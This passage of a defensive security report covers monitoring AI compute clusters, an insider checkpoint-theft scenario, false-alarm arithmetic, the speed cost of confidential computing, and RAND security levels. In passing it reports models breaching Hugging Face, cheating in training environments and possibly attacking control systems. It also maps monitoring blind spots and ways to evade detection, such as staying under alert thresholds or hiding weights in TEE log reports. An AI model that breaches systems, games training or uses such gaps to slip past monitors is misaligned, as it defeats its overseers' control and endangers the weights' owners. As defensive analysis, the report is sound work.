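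The network-monitoring company NETSCOUT summarises one principle of zero trust as collecting as much information as possible, because more data makes policy decisions more accurate. But more data also produces more false alarms, and a SOC gains little from alarms it can't investigate.

### What the AI-specific logs reveal

Most companies already monitor logins, laptops and firewalls. An AI cluster adds several sources:

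| Source | What it records | What deserves an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Who started each job, on which machines, and every crash and restart | An interactive session on a machine that is training a valuable model |
| Model registry (the catalogue of finished models) | Each version's fingerprint, approvals and downloads | A download or a changed fingerprint without an approved release |
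| Checkpoint storage | Reads, writes, copies and refused requests | Someone reading a whole checkpoint when no job has restarted |
| KMS | Which identity asked for which key, and for which checkpoint | Requests for data keys outside a restart |
| HSM | Key operations, custodians' logins, exports and policy changes | Any attempt to export a key |
| Attestation verifier | Each pass and failure, with firmware versions | A machine that passed yesterday and fails today without a maintenance order |
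| DPU flow records | Source, destination, time and number of bytes | A machine contacting a destination it has never used |
| AI gateway | Customer, model and token counts, often with prompts and answers | Many accounts sending similar queries, which may be an attempt to copy the model |

TechTarget's *How to implement zero trust for AI* recommends feeding such data into the company's existing security monitoring platform. This is sensible because a separate system for AI logs would again prevent analysts from seeing everything in one place.

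Analysts can often learn more by comparing two logs than by reading either alone. If the HSM performed 4,096 unwrapping operations and the KMS has no matching requests, someone has probably bypassed the KMS. The SOC can check the gateway's token count against the DPU's byte count in the same way. The example fleet sends out 4 megabytes of text per second, so if 6 megabytes per second are leaving, the SOC needs to explain the difference. Formatting and encryption account for some of it, and the operator should measure how much they add on a normal day.

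These comparisons only work if identifiers can be matched across logs. The KMS may record a workload certificate, the DPU a network address and the scheduler a job number, so an analyst needs a reliable record of which certificate, address and job belonged together at any given time. The machines' clocks must also agree. If one is five minutes slow, a key request can appear to precede the login that made it possible.

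Guo and Tomlinson want records that trace each piece of data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Such records help with poisoning as well as theft. If the SOC discovers that someone altered a dataset on 3 May, it can look up which training runs read it afterwards. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that accelerators and their drivers often lack sufficient monitoring. None of the sources in the table records what one accelerator reads from another over NVLink.

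A missing log can also be a sign of a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safety filter that did not run on some of Anthropic's traffic for eleven months. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a working filter that finds nothing to flag. The SOC should therefore send each control a harmless test case every day and raise an alert if the control doesn't respond.

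### An insider steals a checkpoint

Suppose a researcher on the run-42 team decides to sell its latest checkpoint. She has a managed laptop, a security key and a plausible reason to look at the run.

1. **Friday, 19:00.** She logs in. The identity service records a known person on a healthy device at a slightly unusual hour. This isn't worth an analyst's time, but the SOC's software should keep it on record. The decision point can ask her to touch her security key again.
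2. **19:05.** She requests two hours of access to debug a failed run, and a colleague approves. The scheduler has no record of a failure. That mismatch should raise an alert, and the SOC can ask the approver about it and suspend the grant.
3. **19:20.** She starts a job on one eight-GPU server, using a container image that nobody on the team has used before. The scheduler's log should trigger an alert because the job combines a new image with access to a checkpoint. The SOC can pause the job.
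4. **19:22.** The job asks the KMS for all 4,096 data keys, although run-42 has not restarted. The response here is to refuse the keys.
5. **19:23 to 19:50.** The job reads the 2 terabytes of weights at 10 gigabits per second. It ignores the other 12 terabytes of the checkpoint, which someone debugging the training would probably want. The storage log should raise an alert, and the SOC can revoke the job's identity and close its open connections.
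6. **Over the weekend.** Her grant expired at 21:05, but the job still has its copy. It compresses the weights to 144 gigabytes and saves them in her team's shared storage under a dull name. An alert should follow when an identity that has just read weights writes a very large file elsewhere. The SOC can lock the file.
7. **Monday.** Her program starts sending the file to an outside storage account at 10 megabits per second. The DPU records a new destination, and the SOC can cut the route. If it takes ten minutes, she has sent 750 megabytes, about half a percent of the file.

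The KMS can release all the keys in about four seconds, so no analyst can intervene at the fourth step. It needs a standing rule, for example to release the first 50 keys and hold the rest until a second person approves. The outbound transfer would take 32 hours, which gives people time to act, but it is the SOC's last chance to intervene.

A cleverer thief would wait for a real restart, when thousands of key requests are normal. The rule should therefore compare each request with the scheduler's list of machines taking part in the restart, which would not include her server. She might also know the rules and stay just below their thresholds, so the SOC should keep the thresholds secret from the people it monitors. If her approver is her accomplice, the question at the second step achieves nothing, but the later alerts still work.

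### The arithmetic of false alarms

If each machine produces 1 gigabyte of logs a day, 10,000 machines produce 10 terabytes. Storing this is manageable, since run-42 alone writes eight checkpoints a day totalling 112 terabytes, but finding the few important lines in the logs is harder.

Suppose the SOC's rules examine 100 million events a day and wrongly flag one in 100,000. Analysts then get 1,000 false alerts a day, which take about 167 hours to review at ten minutes each. If there is one real intrusion a day and the rules always catch it, only one alert in 1,001 is real. If real intrusions happen once a year, analysts see 365,000 false alerts for each one.

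If a log line averages 500 bytes, 10 terabytes contain 20 billion lines, and the same error rate would produce 200,000 false alerts. The SOC reduces these lines to 100 million events by discarding or summarising 99.5% of them before any rule examines them. Evidence in the discarded lines can still help a later investigation, but it won't trigger an alert.

Correlation reduces the number of alerts by requiring several kinds of evidence about the same person or program. Suppose there are three groups of rules, one for logins, one for keys and storage, and one for the network. Each group produces a third of the 1,000 false alerts, scattered at random over 20,000 people and programs. Each also has an 80% chance of detecting a real theft.

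| When the SOC calls an analyst | False alerts | Chance of detecting a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Any group raises an alert | 1,000 a day | 99% |
| Two groups flag the same identity on the same day | About 17 a day | 90% |
| All three flag the same identity on the same day | One every 11 days | 51% |

Two out of three is clearly the best of these rules, but real false alarms are not scattered at random. When a training run fails at midnight, the engineers who rescue it log in at an odd hour, request keys and move large files, so they set off all three groups at once. A thief can also spread the theft over several days or use a different identity for each step. In the checkpoint example, a rule limited to one day would miss the link between Friday's events and Monday's.

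Narrow rules avoid many false alerts because they examine rare events. A rule that examines 2,000 key requests a day and is wrong about 1% of them produces 20 false alerts a day. A rule that detects reads of a decoy checkpoint is even narrower. No legitimate job needs that checkpoint, so almost any attempt to read it deserves an immediate response.

A narrow, custom rule at the State Department exposed the 2023 theft of US government email that followed the loss of Microsoft's signing key. The rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", analysed a log of access to individual emails, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* reports that the suspicious entries contained an unexpected application ID. The rule did not prevent the theft of about 60,000 emails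 from the department (Fortune, 2024).

Narrow rules catch only attacks anticipated by whoever wrote them, so broader detection of unusual behaviour is still useful for new attacks. Hugging Face credited it with helping to detect the July intrusion, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. The SOC can reserve immediate calls for narrow rules and correlated evidence, and use general anomalies as supporting evidence.

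### Using AI to sort the alerts

A language model can gather the relevant logs for an alert, summarise them and suggest whether the alert is real. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested how much this helps analysts in a study with Dropzone AI, which sells such a tool. According to the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, 148 participants investigated two alerts, one about Amazon cloud storage and one about Microsoft's identity service. The researchers scored each answer by how many of seven expected points it covered.

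Participants with the tool finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that they were also 22% to 29% more accurate. But Virtualization Review (2025) reported smaller gaps for each alert. Accuracy was 97% with the tool and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. The Alliance's larger figures may come from a different measure.

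The study is weak evidence about how the tool would perform in an AI cluster, partly because of the vendor's role and partly because both alerts had already been escalated for investigation. A real SOC has to find one such alert among a thousand. A tool that wrongly dismisses 5% of real intrusions might still look excellent in daily use, because so few alerts come from real intrusions. There seem to be no independent measurements under these conditions. Until there are, an operator can plant simulated thefts among the ordinary alerts and count how many the tool escalates.

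OpenAI uses AI in stages to monitor its own models. It says that small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and tool use. If the first stage passes on one event in 1,000 and the second passes on one in 1,000 of those, people have to review only 100 of every 100 million events. But if each stage catches 90% of the real cases that reach it, the two together catch only 81%.

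People also dismiss real alerts. In 2026 Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. The warnings concerned cheating by models, not theft, but a SOC that receives hundreds of alerts a day faces the same pressure to dismiss them. Anthropic responded by tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings, and a SOC can similarly require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second analyst recheck a random sample.

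### The SOC as a target

A central SOC lets the operator monitor every cluster and order responses from one place, but it also gives attackers a single target. Its tools can revoke identities, isolate machines and close network routes, and its logs show the layout of the whole facility and sometimes contain passwords that programs recorded by mistake.

An attacker who takes over the SOC can delete the evidence of a theft or switch off the rule that would have detected it. The attacker can also do damage without stealing anything, for example by revoking run-42's identity on 20,000 rented accelerators, which would waste at least $100,000 an hour at the earlier price of $5 per accelerator-hour.

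The operator can limit the SOC's power without dividing its view:

- The SOC's credentials should let it refuse and revoke access but never grant it. An intruder could then stop work but could not use the SOC to decrypt a checkpoint.
- A single analyst, or an automatic rule, can pause one job or hold one key request. Stopping a whole cluster should need two people, with a documented exception for emergencies.
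- Machines should send their logs to storage that nobody can alter or delete for a fixed period, under an account that the SOC's administrators don't control.
- Someone outside the SOC should review its searches. An analyst who looks up where the newest checkpoints are stored may have a good reason, but the SOC shouldn't be the only judge of that.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* recommends several independent controls for each security objective and warns that models may attack the control systems. The SOC should therefore coordinate these controls rather than replace them, so that the KMS still refuses improper requests and the DPU still blocks unapproved routes when the SOC is offline.

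### Users' prompts

Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' queries and the model's responses so that an operator can detect attempts to copy the model. This takes relatively little storage. The example fleet's answers amount to about 346 gigabytes a day, less than 4% of the volume of the facility's other logs. But an operator who keeps these answers for ninety days has 31 terabytes of customers' private conversations in one place.

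Most SOC work doesn't require the text of prompts and responses. An analyst can use account names, times and token counts to detect a flood of queries. The text can stay in a separate encrypted store, and an analyst who needs it should have to cite a specific case and get a colleague's approval. A short retention period also limits what a thief can take, although it may erase the evidence of a slow attack before anyone notices the attack.

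### Monitoring machines the operator can't inspect

A trusted execution environment (TEE) also prevents the operator's SOC from seeing inside it. Guo and Tomlinson recommend both confidential computing and monitoring the communication between programs, but they do not explain how an operator should combine the two.

From outside the TEE, the SOC can still see when a job starts and ends, its attestation results, its requests for keys and how much data it sends, but not the files, programs or prompts inside. In the checkpoint example, the first four alerts and the last would work much as before, but the file the thief saves over the weekend would appear only as a large encrypted object.

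A monitoring program inside the TEE can recover some of the lost detail, but an attacker could use its reports to send data out. If an attacker took over the software in 1,000 such machines and replaced each machine's daily gigabyte of logs with pieces of the compressed model, all 144 gigabytes would leave the TEEs in about three and a half hours. The attacker would still have to get the data out of the log store. To limit this risk, the reports should have a fixed format, a small size limit and a single destination. A customer who wants privacy from the model's owner also has to be able to check that the monitoring program doesn't copy prompts.

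### Facilities shared by a cloud provider and a developer

When a developer rents its cluster from a provider, neither company has all the logs. The provider has records from the buildings, the baseboard management controllers and usually the DPUs. The developer has records of its employees' logins, the model registry and the purpose of each job. In the example, the developer could see that the researcher's explanation was false, but the provider might be the only one to see the transfer on Monday.

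The State Department's rule in 2023 depended on such an arrangement. The department could set it up only because it had paid for a more expensive tier of Microsoft's cloud, according to PC Gamer's report on the official review of the intrusion. Customers without that tier lacked the relevant log.

A developer should settle in the contract which logs it receives, how quickly they arrive and how long the provider keeps them. If logs arrive an hour late, a twenty-minute transfer will have finished before the developer can see it in them. The contract should also name the people at the provider who can cut a network route at night on the developer's request. The developer may not want to tell the provider which machines hold its most valuable model, so the two companies can exchange alerts that identify machines by number, without the developer disclosing what runs on them.

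### What the laboratories changed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their monitoring in 2026, largely in response to the behaviour of their own models. OpenAI says in its technical report that it is establishing a common baseline of monitoring for identities, networks and control systems across its research environments. It is also adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that trigger alerts when accessed, and detection of unusually large transfers. Coverage in the research clusters was probably uneven before, since OpenAI is only now establishing a common baseline.

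OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning now page the safety, security and research teams together, at any hour, for the most severe alerts. The company is writing rules for which behaviours require escalation, who can pause or isolate a system and who can approve restarting it. It is also developing tools to stop an entire category of tests at once, and to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page. OpenAI said in August that it had extended monitoring to every use as an agent of Astra, a model it suspected of having critical hacking ability.

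OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the response can take an hour. In that time, an attacker could send 4.5 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second but only 4.5 gigabytes at 10 megabits per second, so this schedule protects weights only where strict outbound limits apply. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but this is a lenient test because the company already knew which behaviour to look for.

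More sensors will help only if the new escalation rules get warnings to people who act on them. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article from the security advisory firm IANS, reports that the firm's experts think the postmortem leaves open which controls and standards the industry should adopt.

Anthropic expanded monitoring on its machines to detect unexpected behaviour as it happens, and extended its later review of transcripts to most internal use of AI agents. Before July, it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The office of US Representative Casar points out in a letter that the earliest of Anthropic's disclosed incidents went undetected for about three months. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found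 this incident.

Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap set a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards "eyes on everything", meaning central records of all its critical AI development activities and AI systems that search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. By the same date, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyber attacks through some of its products. The roadmap doesn't explain how Anthropic will protect the central records, which would be among the most valuable targets in the company.

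## Estimating the cost in speed, reliability and staff time

Most of the controls described so far mainly take up staff time. Confidential computing in trusted execution environments (TEEs) also slows down the accelerators, usually the most expensive equipment in the building. Measured losses for inference alone range from under 1% on well-tuned systems to 88% for a model too large for its GPU's memory.

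### Measured losses in inference speed

NVIDIA's 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that inference on its Blackwell chips runs at up to 98% of normal speed. The fourteen results in the post's table show losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%, so 98% is close to the best case and about 96% is a more realistic figure for a buyer to plan around.

Other teams have tested the older H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports losses below 7% for most typical queries, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 4.4% to 7.5%. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports losses at least twice as large.

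For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting a low overhead. However, they compared confidential and normal mode on the same machine each time, and they published unfavorable results too.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Load | Loss of normal throughput |
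|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100-generation GPUs | Several language models | Typical queries | Below 7% for most |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 NVL | Llama2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
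| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues report these results as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed. Those percentages equal the extra capacity an operator needs to serve the same traffic. The team recommends 15% to 25% spare capacity as a starting point. In their tests, the larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and 40 in normal mode, so a test under light load can overstate the system's capacity.

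Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause of the losses they measured. Software is the most likely reason these losses differ so much from the other H100 results, because software settings made a very large difference on the B200.

### Why small transfers suffer most

A confidential GPU and its processor exchange data through an encrypted staging buffer. Larger blocks take longer to encrypt, but every transfer also has a fixed set-up time, which Asad and Grunseid measured at 3 to 6 microseconds. Transfers of 64 megabytes reached 9.6 gigabytes per second, while transfers of 4 kilobytes reached only 0.13.

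At each step of generating text with a language model, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands to start calculations, then reads back one new token for each user. On a B200, each command took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. For a model with 9 billion weights on the vLLM server, the extra delay on about 185 commands per step added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, so the model lost a third of its speed.

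The extra 2.28 milliseconds stays about the same when the GPU has more work to do. If a larger batch lengthened the normal step to 20 milliseconds, the loss would be about 10%. In *EnclaveX* (2026), losses on NVIDIA's H200 also shrank as batches and inputs grew. Fixed delays may also explain why Wang and colleagues' larger model lost more than the smaller one. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so its steps contain relatively little calculation and the delays take up a larger share of the time.

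Better software removes most of this loss. One method records a series of commands once and lets the GPU replay them with a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Another method moves the reading of finished tokens to a separate worker so the GPU doesn't have to wait. The losses of 34% to 39% in the table came from the standard software, without this worker. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that serving programs did not yet include this change by default, so an operator should check for it before attributing the loss to the hardware.

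Slow transfers also slow down the loading of weights. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second from processor to GPU in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 in normal mode. This hardly affects a server that loads its model once and keeps it in GPU memory, but a server whose model doesn't fit has to move parts of it back and forth constantly. In tests for *PipeLLM* (2024), a 66-billion-weight model on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory lost up to 88.2% of its throughput this way.

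### Training across several GPUs

Training appeared to slow down far more than inference on the older hardware. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a training step on four confidential GPUs would take 8.68 times as long as normal, averaged over six models. The largest language model, GPT-2 XL, took 41.6 times as long. Batch sizes ranged from 1,024 for image models to 1 for GPT-2 XL.

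The slowdown comes from combining the GPUs' results. At every step, each GPU calculates corrections to the weights, called gradients, and all the GPUs add theirs together by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, each one encrypts and sends 2(n − 1) pieces and receives and decrypts the same number, for a total of 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per exchange. GPT-2 XL needs 142 exchanges per step, so each of four GPUs performs 142 × 4 × 3 = 1,704 operations. With eight GPUs, each performs 3,976. Inference on a single GPU doesn't involve this traffic.

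Training software normally sends gradients in small pieces so that it can calculate and communicate at the same time. With encryption, sending fewer, larger pieces is faster. Lee and colleagues enlarged the pieces from 44 to 430 megabytes, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs to about threefold.

These results come from an emulation. NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and checked it against a real H100 only for single-GPU training. NVIDIA's later multi-GPU software for the H100 generation left the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, so probably no customer experienced a 41-fold slowdown.

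These estimates are out of date for training within one Blackwell server. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, Blackwell's NVLink encryption reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18%. When they trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s (batch size not stated), encryption lengthened each step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, a 12% loss of speed. A model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of its network for each token lost 10%. The first model lost 19% when it used 8-bit numbers, because the calculations finished sooner and communication took up a larger share of each step.

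Neither study measured training across many servers, which run-42, the example training job, needs. Confidential mode on the B200 blocks direct RDMA transfers between the network card and GPU memory, so the data must go through the processor. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. If exchanges between servers normally take 10% of a training step and can't overlap with calculation, making them 13 times slower would more than double the length of the step. Trusted I/O should remove the detour through the processor once it covers both network cards and GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it.

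### From percentages to money

Suppose an owner's accelerators cost $2 an hour each, less than the rental prices used earlier. Running 100,000 of them for a year costs $1.75 billion, so each percentage point of lost speed costs $17.5 million.

| Loss | Basis | Cost per year for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Tuned inference on four B200s | $26 million |
| 5% | Round planning figure | $87.6 million |
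| 10–12% | Training on eight B200s | $175–210 million |
| 17.5% | Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100 | $307 million |
| 39% | Untuned inference on one B200 | $683 million |

Tuning the software is worth more than $600 million a year at this scale, enough to pay for a large engineering team. The loss to encryption also depends on how the operator divides a model between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's model ran on four GPUs at 94% of its eight-GPU speed, which nearly doubled the output per GPU, and the percentage lost to encryption halved.

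An operator can also limit confidential mode to the machines that hold its most valuable weights. If those machines make up a fifth of the fleet, the 5% loss costs $17.5 million.

Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, spending $87.6 million a year makes sense only if it lowers the annual chance of theft by more than 4.4 percentage points. That calculation leaves out harm to others, so a developer that relies on it will spend too little on protecting a model that thieves could use against the public.

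### Failures and restarts

Security checks at start-up matter more in training than in inference, because one failed part can stop thousands of accelerators. Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 used up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware caused 78% of them, but Meta kept the run productive more than 90% of the time.

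If attestation and key release had added five minutes to each restart, the run would have lost

419 × 5 minutes ≈ 35 hours

or 2.7% of its 1,296 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $1.1 million.

Five minutes per restart is a cautious assumption if the key service can keep up with requests. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports that attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6 seconds. At that total of about 24 seconds per restart, Meta would have lost less than three hours. But checking a much larger model can take longer, and a cluster that overloads its hardware security module (HSM) with key requests could wait for hours.

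Newer data suggests servers have become more reliable while clusters have grown. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. The 2024 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. The newer job spent 95% to 97% of its time training productively.

New hardware can be less dependable. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s, or about 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. The sample is small, and the companies may count failures differently.

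Lablup's data also shows that one failure can lead to many restarts. Its software made 73 automatic attempts, typically 11 minutes apart, to recover from 12 interruptions, and only a third of these recoveries succeeded. At about six attempts per interruption, a five-minute security check on each attempt would add about half an hour.

At 100,000 GPUs, such delays take too much time from training under the usual method, in which every GPU stops when one fails. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a failure would occur every 18 minutes and recovery would take 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Adding five minutes to each recovery would leave 17%.

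Their solution divides the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model, and restarts only the group with the failure. This raises productive time to 80% and would also reduce the output lost to security checks. If there were 20 equal groups and the other 19 kept working, an extra five minutes per failure would reduce the cluster's output by about 1.4% instead of 28%. Operators can reduce the delay further by attesting spare servers before they are needed.

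### When the verifier or the key service is down

Jobs that are already running don't stop immediately if the verifier or the key management service (KMS) goes down. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a model server that already has its weights can keep answering users. But no new server can load the model, and any job that crashes can't restart until the service is back.

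A training job that fails as often as Meta's 2024 run has a 28% chance of crashing during a one-hour outage and a 92% chance during an eight-hour outage. After a crash, 16,384 GPUs sit idle while the job waits, which costs about $33,000 an hour.

A long outage can also affect a job that hasn't crashed. Run-42 needs a new data key for every file it saves, so it can't write an encrypted checkpoint without the KMS. A later crash would destroy all the work since the last save. The job can avoid this by requesting a day's keys in advance. The keys for eight checkpoints, at 4,096 per checkpoint, take up only 1 megabyte of memory. Keeping them there adds little risk because anyone who can read that memory can already read the weights. The job's one-hour identity certificates create a similar problem if the identity service fails, and certificates that last somewhat longer would give staff more time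 to repair it.

Some systems repeat attestation while a machine is running. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), each machine attests again about every 72 minutes. An operator that adopts this must decide what happens if the verifier is unavailable. Stopping every healthy machine would turn a small outage into a large one, so a missed check should trigger an alert and a grace period, while a failed check should stop the machine at once.

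Key release should have no such grace period. The same system withholds the disk key if attestation fails, so the machine doesn't start. An emergency switch that skips attestation would give an attacker a reason to overload the verifier until someone used the switch. A second verifier and a second KMS at another site are safer, if the operator regularly tests a full restart with only one of each.

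### Mixed accelerators, missing tools and patches

Most large operators own some older chips. Chrapek and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential mode didn't support the older A100 or MIG slices. A key-release policy that requires attestation therefore excludes A100s, and each small confidential job needs a whole GPU. Leaving 10,000 older GPUs idle would cost $175 million a year, twice as much as a 5% slowdown across the whole fleet. The scheduler should label machines by the protection they offer and give the older ones work that doesn't involve valuable weights, such as preparing data or training small models.

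Engineers also lose some of their usual tools. Confidential mode disables detailed profiling of GPU programs and precise GPU timers, because both could leak protected data. Without those timers, software that tests several versions of a calculation to pick the fastest gets misleading results. Asad and Grunseid had to replace the software's timing method, and they turned on the GPU's debug mode to trace individual commands. Debug mode would weaken the protection of a machine with real weights, but engineers can reproduce a slowdown on a separate machine with random weights.

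Engineers can't diagnose some faults without examining the weights. In one case at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced silent data corruption to 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion, which had suddenly jumped to enormous values, and then identified the server that had held them. Tracing such faults took from several hours to several days. Access rules need to allow for this kind of inspection, for example with an approved program that searches a checkpoint for abnormal values and reports only where they are.

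Security updates also interrupt jobs, since fixing flaws in processors' TEEs often requires new firmware or microcode. Host maintenance of all kinds already caused 6.2% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job. An operator can install routine updates without extra stops by swapping in updated spare servers whenever the job restarts for another reason. At about nine interruptions a day, replacing 20 servers each time would cover 4,000 servers in roughly three weeks. The key policy has to accept both the old and the new firmware during those weeks, so this method doesn't suit a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

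For such a flaw, the operator should stop the run. Two hours of idle time on 32,000 GPUs costs $128,000, plus the work lost since the last checkpoint, but this is little compared with the value of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions during an incident. It helps to agree beforehand on how long the security team can stop a run without asking executives.

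### Schedulers, specialists and researchers' time

Older schedulers make it harder to give each job its own identity. Slurm normally runs a job under the account of the person who submitted it, so a storage system can't easily distinguish two jobs by the same researcher. Replacing the scheduler during a long run would be too risky. A smaller change is to add a script that registers each job's number with the identity service before the job starts. The AEGIS monitoring system described earlier already ties its security profiles to Slurm job numbers.

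Few people understand all of GPU firmware, InfiniBand, key ceremonies and attestation. The Foundation for American Innovation found that developers often have to improvise their own controls, so each developer needs people who can design a system as well as run it. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, the roughly 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned in 2026 would cost $75 million a year, almost as much as the 5% slowdown.

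Some problems need experts from several companies. In Lablup's cluster, five organisations, including NVIDIA's Korean branch and the maker of the storage equipment, shared one monitoring system. Together they diagnosed a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. Lablup argues that no single team could have isolated it. Zero-trust rules have to let such outsiders see the relevant measurements, through named accounts with time limits, or the rules will leave faults undiagnosed.

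Access requests also take staff time, which is easy to overlook because it isn't billed. Suppose 500 researchers each request access twice a week, and each request takes 12 minutes of the researcher's and approver's time combined. The total is 200 hours a week, the work of five full-time employees, or $2.5 million a year at the same assumed salary. Delays at night can be worse. If a failed run on 16,384 GPUs waits half an hour for an approver to wake up, the idle GPUs cost about $16,000. Approvers for critical jobs should therefore be on call, like the engineers who fix those jobs.

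Inconvenient controls also weaken security when people work around them. A researcher who waits two days for access to a dataset may then copy it somewhere more convenient, where no policy applies. Operators should measure how long access requests take and treat long waits as a security problem.

### An order of adoption

For a developer that runs its own data centres, the following order probably gives the most protection for each dollar:

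1. **Replace permanent access to weights** with security keys, short grants and approval by a second person. This costs a few employees' worth of time and stops many attacks with stolen accounts.
2. **Limit outbound traffic and close off the management network**, with alerts for rare events such as someone opening a decoy checkpoint. These measures barely affect computing speed. Most of the work is finding out which traffic is legitimate.
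3. **Encrypt checkpoints and sign releases** with keys rooted in HSMs. This protects hundreds of stored copies, but the operator also has to pay for a backup key service and restart tests.
4. **Give every job its own identity and isolate untrusted code.** The migration takes a lot of engineering time and may break old workflows, so it should begin with the jobs that handle the most valuable weights.
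5. **Use confidential inference for the most valuable models.** On tuned Blackwell systems, this costs roughly 1% to 8% of throughput, depending on the workload.
6. **Use confidential training across many servers** once the hardware supports fast encrypted transfers between them.

The cost estimates behind this order are partly based on measurements, but the estimates of protection are judgements. Those judgements assume that thieves are more likely to use a stolen account, a dishonest employee or a forgotten copy than to read the memory of a well-guarded server. A developer that rents its servers has less reason to assume this and should move confidential inference to fourth place, after the key service it depends on. A developer that lets AI agents run code that the agents wrote should isolate that code before doing anything else.

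The measures that least affect speed, reliability and staff time should come first, but developers need to plan for the later ones when they buy hardware. A developer that buys accelerators without confidential computing in 2026 may be unable to take the last two steps until it replaces them. If it buys accelerators and processors that support confidential computing, it can leave the feature off for now, since turning it on requires only a change of settings and a GPU reset on the hardware side.

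## Choosing between a connected cluster and an isolated facility

Short-lived permissions, second approvers, encrypted checkpoints and good logs should stop most amateurs and individual professional hackers. They also work fairly well against criminal groups and dishonest employees, provided they cover every copy of the weights. Intelligence agencies are harder to stop because they can exploit flaws that no vendor knows about, bribe staff and tamper with equipment. Confidential computing and limits on outbound traffic make their routine operations harder. But probably no cluster connected to the internet could withstand a leading state's top-priority operation, so a developer has to decide whether some of its models belong in an isolated facility.

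### RAND's controls at the three highest levels

RAND's 2024 benchmarks are cumulative, so a developer at SL5 also needs everything listed for the levels below.

| Area | SL3 | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Approved interfaces only; two approvals for changes to sensitive code; no permanent access | Isolated storage; output limits enforced by hardware | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |
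| Keys | Dedicated machines for keys as well as weights | Strong random keys throughout | No system for recovering lost keys |
| Weights in use | Small, well-reviewed programs | Confidential computing "when available" | Formal verification of key hardware; stronger defences against side channels |
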